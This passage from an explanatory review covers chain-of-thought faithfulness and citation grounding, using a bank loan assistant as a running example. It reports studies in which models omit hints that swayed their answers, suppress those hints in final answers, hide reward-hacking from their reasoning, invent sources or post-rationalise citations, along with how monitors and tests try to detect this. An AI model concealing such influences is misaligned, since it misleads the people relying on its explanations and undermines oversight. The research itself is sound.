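These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young's hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the information. He also notes that the model may have been updated and that the judges applied different criteria. In a few cases the hint may have had no influence, because a model that switched to the hinted option by chance would still count as hiding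 an influence.

A model may also disclose an influence in its chain of thought but omit it from its final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, an applicant who receives only the assistant's final recommendation could miss an influence that the loan officer can read about in the log.

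### What counts as a mention

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a rate of 69.7%. The classifiers differed most on hints that put social pressure on the model.

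| Hint | Cases | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

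For the professor hints, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases. Random labeling at the same overall rates would have produced about 54% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.06. In 883 cases the search and panel found disclosure and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice.

The methods gave different results because they measure different things. Suppose the assistant writes, "A note in the file says head office expects a refusal. The debt ratio is 46%, above the ceiling, so the bank should refuse." A word search counts the note as disclosed. A stricter judge does not, because the text gives the ratio as the reason and mentions the note only in passing. The choice of method changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh by Sonnet,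 at 68.3%.

Young doesn't claim that any of the three classifiers is correct, and he had no human labels to compare them with. Even the strict classifier uses only the text, so its labels can show whether the assistant presents the note as a reason for its answer, but not whether the note actually was a reason. Young recommends reporting the range of results across several classifiers, which would at least stop readers from mistaking a difference between classifiers for a difference between models.

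### Cutting and corrupting the text

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer by changing the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer was the same after one sentence as after five, the last four had made no difference. They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the first model continue. One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

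The results varied widely between tasks. Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science sets. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra computing time but did not improve its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden information that helped the model. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

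Written reasoning that has no effect on the answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it. The assistant might divide 1,840 by 4,000 internally, write out the same division, and refuse because of the internal result. Lanham and colleagues accept this and claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the answer depends on it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that dependence on the written reasoning increases with the difficulty of the question. They took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the model either recovered the right answer or followed the false step to a wrong one.

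| Questions | Usual accuracy | Followed the false step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These rows also differ in the kind of mistake introduced, since only the mathematics problems had their numbers changed. Jia and Mu therefore changed numbers in the hard set's arithmetic problems too, and the model followed the false step in 64.5% of cases. When they inserted false verbal claims into the school mathematics problems, the model followed them in only 6.5% of cases. So the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of mistake.

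How the model recovered is less settled. The share of recoveries judged to have silently ignored the false step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The share of wrong answers does not depend on that judgement, but a wrong answer may have causes other than the false step. In one sample of answers to the hard questions that had been classed as following the false step, human annotators thought the model had ignored it in 40% of cases. Any misleading sentence may also easily mislead a model that can barely do the task, so a wrong answer does not necessarily show that the model needed the sentence it originally wrote.

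A language model can easily divide 1,840 by 4,000, so the assistant might still recommend refusal if somebody changed the 46% in its written reasoning to 36%. For an applicant with irregular income and eight overlapping debts, the recommendation might depend on every line of that reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from models' chains of thought and counted how often the answer changed. On school mathematics, it changed for 87.5% of sentences from OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% from GPT-5.4. Kimi-K2.5 could hardly solve these problems without a chain of thought, yet its answer changed for only 1.4% of sentences. One likely explanation is repetition. If a model states a ratio twice, deleting either statement changes nothing, even though deleting both might.

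They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a developer rewards the model for successful attempts. This explanation is less well supported than the scores themselves. Grok-4's developer had not disclosed its training method, so they classified its reasoning mode as lacking such training based on its behaviour, which was what they wanted to explain. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

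### Removing the concepts behind the text

All of these tests treat the model as a closed box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five small open models with sparse autoencoders. Each model answered a question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. At the point where it was about to answer, the researchers listed the features active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

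Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer with the shared features removed)

A large drop shows that the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the model had written its reasoning. Removing the same number of random features from outside the shared set had almost no effect, so the drop was not caused simply by removing features. But the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the drop. A case with above-median overlap was only about 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop. In a case study, some shared features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

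Wang and colleagues treat a larger Δ*p* as evidence of greater faithfulness, but that inference is open to doubt. They tested only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer. A feature that represented "the answer is B" could therefore be active in both runs, and removing it would make B less likely regardless of how the model reached B. The test shows that comparing lists of concepts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the sentences in a chain of thought describe the computation correctly.

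### Predicting answers to changed questions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test of whether an explanation helps a reader predict a model's answers. The reader, who may be a person or another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered version. The reader then predicts again after seeing the model's explanation. Researchers run the model on the altered question and compare both predictions with its actual answer. If loan officers predicted the assistant's answers correctly on 70 of 100 altered applications without its reasoning and on 82 with it, the reasoning would have raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

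The test needs a round without the explanation because officers can predict some decisions without it. If someone lowers the applicant's debts to $1,700 a month, the ratio becomes 42.5%, and any officer who knows the ceiling will predict approval. The result also depends on which details testers change. Reasoning that mentions only the debt ratio would score well if testers changed only debts and incomes, but would fail if they changed the postcode, because it omits the postcode's effect on the decision.

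*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes this kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. The score then depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. For example, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to explain their own unusual behaviour after the fact, and gave the explanations to five other models as readers. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of the readers. After training, they helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

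### The argument that chain of thought is not explainability

Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter (244 of 1,000) of recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. They argue that this is a mistake. In their view, a chain of thought is faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They collect cases in which models fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

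The hint experiments show that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, and in other cases the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning. A model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later add a hypotenuse of 13 to the other sides, without noting any correction. It must have got the 13 from computation that it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues also describe research that traced the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered pattern for adding numbers of about that size with features that calculate sums. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation wasn't a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can describe a familiar method instead of the one it used.

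Their conclusion is more moderate than the paper's title. They say chain of thought is not sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They recommend that developers keep using it to communicate, but check it by intervening on the text or the model's internals before relying on it for important decisions.

Their definition seems wrong to require that a faithful explanation be sound. Under that requirement, "I refused because of the postcode" would be unfaithful even when it was true, because the postcode is a bad reason. But the validator wants exactly that explanation if the postcode did cause the refusal.

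Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. A model's computation runs through many components in parallel, so any short text about it has to omit something. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the whole text of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so those chains had influenced the answer.

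A second argument is that models would often mention the hint if they had more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint:

average of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that adopted the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. For one model and a hint from a professor, this chance came close to 0.9 with 16 responses. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.89, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and the loan officer reads only one chain of thought, not the best of 16. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the chance barely rose for subtler hints, which they take as evidence against luck, but it would also barely rise for a model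 that almost never mentions those hints.

Their strongest evidence separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Suppose the assistant gives refusal a probability of 0.30. The validator adds a note that head office expects a refusal, but keeps the original reasoning in place, and the probability rises to 0.50. The direct effect is 0.20. The validator then removes the note and inserts the reasoning that the assistant wrote when the note was there, and the probability is 0.55. The effect through the text is 0.25, even if that reasoning never mentions the note. In symbols, with *x* and *c* for the original input and reasoning and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ for the versions with the hint,

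direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

effect through the text = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The professor hint's effect through the reasoning text was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the answer was not already settled before the reasoning was written. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could act this way by slightly biasing many sentences, with the bias accumulating even though no sentence mentions the hint. The paper tests for such effects by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers.

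The reply therefore shows that a missing hint isn't enough to infer that the stated reasoning is false or had no effect. But the text may still be a poor answer to the question "why?". If the head-office note led the assistant to write a one-sided argument, and the argument led to the refusal, the argument was a real cause, but the officer still doesn't know about the note's influence, which matters most. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention isn't proof of unfaithfulness.

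Their measurements also depended on a weak judge, the model that looked for mentions of the hint. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If those figures come from one sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators more often. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that blank out the text or make the tested model unlearn a step, using only texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

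### Training models to disclose more

A model trained to mention hints might learn to mention only the kinds of hint used in training. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about one such method, whose test cases closely resembled its training cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) try a more general target, rewarding a model when its reasoning helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. One of their prompts warns the model about this test and tells it to include everything that could affect those answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in a position paper that developers should check a model's description of itself against its behaviour on many related inputs, since a single response can look coherent even if the description is wrong.

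Jia, Benton and Easley instead try to weaken the shortcut from prompt to answer. In one of their tasks, an arithmetic problem comes with a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time. The model earns a reward for correct answers, so ordinary training can teach it to copy the guess while writing an unrelated calculation. In their method, the model answers normally, but when training updates its parameters, the software blocks the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, so the model has to learn mainly through what it writes. They report that this and three related methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

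Before using these methods, Jia and colleagues checked their measures of faithfulness on Qwen3-8B, which disclosed hints 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which did so 54.3% of the time. One measure, the change in the answer when the model could no longer see its reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order. They conclude that this measure is unreliable. But the measure could be right, because a model may disclose hints more often and still depend less on its written reasoning.

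### Monitorability

A bank may only want to know whether the assistant is using postcodes, and may not need a complete account of each recommendation. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader, often another model, can detect a particular property of a system's behaviour from what the system writes. In a review of earlier work, Young credits Meek and colleagues with the distinction between monitorability and faithfulness, and cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the computation.

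Suppose the validator changes the postcodes in 100 applications and finds that the postcode altered the recommendation in 50 of them. A monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning flags 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others. The assistant is then fairly monitorable for this property, even if its arithmetic is partly invented. If the assistant mentioned the postcode in its reasoning for every application, it would disclose every case in which the postcode mattered, but a monitor that looked for such mentions would be useless because it would flag all 100.

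Jia and Mu argue that monitoring is undermined on easy tasks because the model ignores its written reasoning, and on hard tasks because the model follows mistakes in that reasoning before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems too pessimistic for a bank, where a monitor that finds a false debt in the reasoning can still stop the recommendation before the officer acts on it. The claim about easy tasks is harder to dismiss, because the assistant doesn't have to write down an influence that it can use without writing.

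Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. According to Young's account of Chen and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra. A bank that relied on a monitor would therefore have to retest it whenever the assistant's underlying model changed. The tests would preferably use real applications as well as planted hints, because a model may mention a conspicuous note from head office but never mention a postcode.

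## Grounding in retrieved sources

The bank's assistant ends its recommendation with a citation to paragraph 12 of the lending policy. Anyone at the bank can open the manual and check the claim against that paragraph without knowing anything about the model, whereas a loan officer cannot compare the assistant's chain of thought with the computation behind it. The citation also suggests that the assistant got the claim from paragraph 12, but reading the paragraph can't confirm that.

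### When a source supports a claim

Rashkin and colleagues (2023) formalised grounding as "attributable to identified sources". In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) describe the test as whether the claim holds "according to" the source. For example, "According to paragraph 12, the ceiling for personal loans is 43%" passes if paragraph 12 sets that ceiling for personal loans.

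A grounded claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edited a set of passages so that they dated the first iPhone to 1967. A language model given these passages answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited the passages, which supported its answer. Similarly, the bank's assistant could cite last year's manual correctly and get this year's ceiling wrong. A claim can also be true without being grounded, as when the assistant gives the right ceiling but cites nothing.

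Grounding also fails when the cited source is real but about something else, such as the 43% ceiling for mortgages in paragraph 31. A clinical assistant could make a more dangerous mistake of this kind by citing a real trial and reporting its result correctly, but attributing it to a different drug.

### Another use of the word "faithfulness"

Researchers who evaluate RAG systems often use "faithfulness" for agreement between an answer and a text. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a method for checking biomedical answers, divides an answer into claims, labels each one by whether the evidence supports or contradicts it, and calculates

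"faithfulness" = number of supported claims / number of claims

An answer with eight supported claims out of ten would score 0.8, whatever led the model to make them. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) reports such a score for a system that answers questions from the clinical guidelines of NICE, a British health body. On 70 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.995 with retrieved passages and 0.348 without them. The lower score can only reflect agreement between the model's answers and a text it had not been given.

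A doctor has good reason to want a high score of this kind, but it measures grounding. The bank's validator needs faithfulness in a different sense, which concerns what produced the output. The two senses are easy to confuse because a RAG developer and an interpretability researcher could both report "faithfulness of 0.99" for the same system after measuring different things.

### Citation recall and precision

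Suppose the assistant writes four sentences about the lending policy and attaches five citations.

| Sentence | Paragraphs cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling for personal loans is 43%. | 12 | Paragraph 12 sets this ceiling |
| Car loans count towards the debt ratio. | 13 and 14 | Paragraph 13 counts all instalment debts, and paragraph 14 lists car loans among them |
| An officer may approve a ratio of up to 45%. | 20 and 31 | Paragraph 20 allows this, but paragraph 31 is about mortgages |
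| The applicant may apply again after 30 days. | None | None |

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, here three of four, or 75%. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. Four of the five are needed to support their sentences, so precision is 80%. If the rule required each cited paragraph to support its sentence alone, paragraphs 13 and 14 would both count as incorrect and precision would fall to 40%, although the officer needs both.

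Developers need to measure both precision and recall because they could raise recall by attaching every retrieved paragraph to every sentence. Precision would then drop sharply, and the officer would have to read every paragraph to find the relevant one.

Checking thousands of sentences by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually automate it with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first text is the cited paragraphs, and the second is the assistant's sentence. The same model can be used to find unneeded citations. A cited paragraph is unneeded if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence is still supported without it, as is the case with paragraph 31.

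These scores have several weaknesses. Models often attach citations to fragments, and a program can't check "it is 43%" until "it" is replaced with what it refers to. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), half of the cited fragments had four tokens or fewer. One question asked how long a character named Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cited three passages for the book's title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months". If precision were averaged over all citations, each of the three for the title could raise the score. Entailment models are also less reliable when support depends on several steps of reasoning. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which the accuracy of automatic evaluators fell to about 50% in complex cases.

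### How often citations hold up

According to Abbas and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that early generative search engines fully supported only about half of their sentences with citations. Some chatbots also invented sources. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that more than 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini, and 25.5% of those from ChatGPT, could not be found on PubMed, an index of medical research. The specialised tool OpenEvidence invented none. These figures measure only whether the cited papers existed, so a real but irrelevant paper would have passed.

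A model that can cite only numbered passages in its input has less opportunity to invent a source. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, and found that it never cited a document outside the five it had received. The more common problem in such systems is that the cited passages are real but don't sufficiently support the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych separate this problem from wrong answers. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document has answered correctly, but its citation doesn't show that Kinshasa is the capital. The researchers call this citation failure. If the model answers "1960", no citations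 could support that answer, so they count it as a response failure.

They gave 18 language models questions with about 20 documents each, including all those needed for the answer, and measured what share of the necessary documents each model cited. The table gives results for four of the models, counting only questions they answered correctly.

| Model | Answer stated in one document | Yes-or-no answer inferred from one document | Answer requires a chain of two to four documents | Questions about invented news articles, mostly needing two documents |
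|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

All but the smallest models cited almost perfectly when one document was enough. When it had to combine several, even GPT-5.2 failed to cite about one in eight of the necessary documents on questions it had answered correctly. Users of a deployed search or legal tool could fare worse, because the tool must first find the right documents among millions, and they also see its wrong answers. The bank's officer can probably expect a good citation for the ceiling itself, but has more reason to check any claim that depends on a definition in one paragraph and an exception in another.

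### Support and influence

Citation recall and precision measure corroborative attribution, which is whether a source supports a claim. Contributive attribution is whether the source influenced the model to make the claim. Citation faithfulness requires both, and Wallat and colleagues also require the cited passage to be among those the model retrieved.

| | The passage influenced the claim | The passage did not influence the claim |
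|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the claim** | The assistant reads the 43% ceiling in paragraph 12 and cites it: a faithful citation | The assistant remembers a 43% ceiling from its training and finds paragraph 12 to match: a post-rationalised citation |
| **The passage does not support the claim** | The assistant takes 43% from the mortgage rule in paragraph 31 and applies it to a personal loan | The assistant remembers 43% and cites a paragraph about opening hours |

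The officer sees the same text and citation in both cells of the top row. If separate software matches passages to the finished answer, the citation is no evidence that the passage influenced the answer. If the model writes the citation itself, the passage may have influenced the claim, but it did not necessarily do so. Other systems make the model select its evidence first and then write from it, which ties the answer more closely to the sources but requires more calls to the model.

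If an officer finds that paragraph 12 does set a ceiling of 43%, that confirms the number however the assistant arrived at it. So it seems too strong to say, as Abbas and colleagues do, that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" when it agrees with a claim it did not produce. But whether the passage influenced the answer still matters, because the officer may not have read the other paragraphs. Suppose paragraph 15 sets a ceiling of 40% for people who have been in their jobs for less than a year. An assistant that starts from a remembered 43% and looks for agreement will find paragraph 12 and may miss the exception. The citation will look perfect, and only someone who knows the whole manual will notice that the exception is missing.

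Researchers also disagree about what a model should cite when it can answer from its training alone. Buchmann and Gurevych expect it to cite the relevant documents anyway, because readers need them to verify the claim. Wallat and colleagues think it should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source, because a citation implies that the information came from the document. Omitting the citation would leave the officer with nothing to check. A system could satisfy both aims by labelling the claim as coming from memory and listing paragraph 12 as a place to confirm it, but only if it could identify which claims came from memory.

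### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer in a different way. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

They tested the second condition on Command R+, using a set of 1,444 real user questions called Natural Questions. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included that passage in the input and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two. It had already given the answer without the Nixon passage,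 so that citation could hardly show where the answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They pasted four consecutive words from the model's sentence into another passage and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

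The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage for the same claim on Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for the question but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| Cited, but for a different claim | 290 of 525 (55%) | 9 of 69 (13.0%) |
| Unrelated to the question | 116 of 936 (12%) | 40 of 371 (10.8%) |

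Wallat and colleagues summarise their result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited in one version of the test, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The two models responded about equally often to unrelated passages but very differently to relevant ones. This may be because Wallat and colleagues used only uncited passages that Command R+ had rated as relevant. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes closer to supporting the answer than a speech by Nixon does. The researchers checked this by giving the model only the altered passage. It produced the original statement in 57 of the 273 cases, compared with 111 when it received all the passages it had first cited. Some altered passages may therefore have been informative, or the model may have answered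 from memory. A run with no passages would have helped to separate these explanations. Command R+ could also add a citation without dropping another.

Khan and Bhuyan's main addition was a control that ran the same test without the planted words. For the 14.0% figure, the control rate is zero by design, because they had chosen passages that the model did not cite, and removing the four words restores the exact input that produced the original answer. The control matters more when any citation of the passage counts. When the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for something else, 58 of 69 answers (84%) cited that passage somewhere, but all 69 did so without the planted words. When an unrelated passage contained no planted words, the four tested models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so an unrelated passage rarely attracts citations by itself.

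The other three models in that test were search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents cited the altered passage in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, close to the original model's 14.0%. Across four sets of questions, no agent was detectably better than the original model, and one was worse on a set drawn from web pages, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. One would expect this from a reward that ignores citations. However, Khan and Bhuyan could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points, and they gave every model the same five passages, so an agent that chooses its own searches might behave differently.

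A model that moves its citation might be following instructions, since it was prompted to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage contained the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not examine the cases by hand to see how often it applied.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read "Heath Ledger" in the right article and then cited the wrong one. A model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the passage with the best support would pass the planting test every time, although all its citations would be post-rationalised. The test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it can't measure what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

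### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas and colleagues tested the first of the two conditions. At the bank, the validator could change 43% to 45% in every retrieved paragraph and run the application again. If the assistant then gives the ceiling as 45%, it used the manual, but if it still gives 43%, the number came from memory.

The researchers did this with dates and other numbers in answers to 800 factual questions. They chose a value that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They discarded cases where the model gave neither value or the question contained the original value. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. The model wrote 1037, the correct year, and cited two of the passages that contradicted it.

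| Model | Claims that kept the original value | Number of those with a citation | Entailment model's ability to identify them (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 | 0.553 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 | 0.506 |
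| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 | 0.540 |

The models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to remembered claims about as often as to claims taken from the passages. The share of remembered claims rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice as large. The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's largest models.

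An earlier version of the test counted too many answers as remembered because the researchers had replaced values in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test still counted the answer as remembered. The researchers found the mistake when people judged a sample without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of this mistake. Correcting it reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On questions that ask for lists, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

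The difference between the two tests explains why Abbas and colleagues found lower rates than Wallat and colleagues better than this artefact does. Wallat and colleagues pasted words into a passage to test whether the citation would change, while Abbas and colleagues changed a fact to test whether the answer would. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the artefact is the most important reason for their lower rates. It explains why their own first figures were too high, but a forgotten title could not have inflated the results of Wallat and colleagues, who did not replace any values.

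The corrected rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims kept the original value, compared with 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and the researchers accept that they partly measured resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest changes therefore come closest to measuring where a claim came from.

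Qwen2.5-14B sometimes reported the false value but questioned it. It gave December 20, 2029 as the date of the last episode of *Jersey Shore*, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers found 140 such answers and counted them as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may have two sufficient sources for the same claim. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. When the passages were still accurate, they agreed with the model's memory, and either could have produced the answer. For those claims, "did the model use the passage?" may have no simple answer. The test shows which source prevails when the two conflict, which rarely happens in ordinary use. It is still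 useful to the bank, because such a conflict arises when the bank changes its ceiling and the assistant remembers the old one.

### What checking for support can detect

The last column of the table gives the probability that the entailment model finds less support for a random remembered claim than for a random claim taken from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5, and none of the results differed reliably from that. Three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking for support cannot reveal post-rationalised citations, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

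The conclusion is right for ordinary citations, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. A post-rationalised citation supports its claim by definition, so even a perfect entailment model would classify it as supported. In the experiment, however, the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. None of the 35 remembered claims from Qwen2.5-7B had a cited passage that contained its value, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims taken from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model failed to detect the contradiction and gave the remembered claims higher support scores on average (0.329 compared with 0.214). This is a reason to doubt the automated recall and precision scores too, at least for claims that depend on a single date or figure.

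Another way to measure influence is to delete a passage and see how much less likely the model becomes to write the claim. If three paragraphs of the manual mention the 43% ceiling, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even if the assistant relied on that paragraph. ContextCite, a method that deletes passages in many combinations, also performed at chance on Qwen2.5-7B's claims.

The best method compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. If the model already assigns a high probability to "1037" without the passages, adding them changes that probability little. This method scored 0.79 on average, but it detects what the model had already learned, which is different from what it used. It would also flag too many sound citations. Suppose 8 of 100 claims come from the model's memory, and a detector finds 6 of them but wrongly flags 15 of the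 other 92. Only 6 of its 21 flags would be correct. For the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, at any threshold.

### The components that produce a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether it adds a citation. They asked it short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After the model's answer, the researchers measured its preference for the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop. They then copied activations from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference each component restored:

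score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component from the first run into the second raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the difference.

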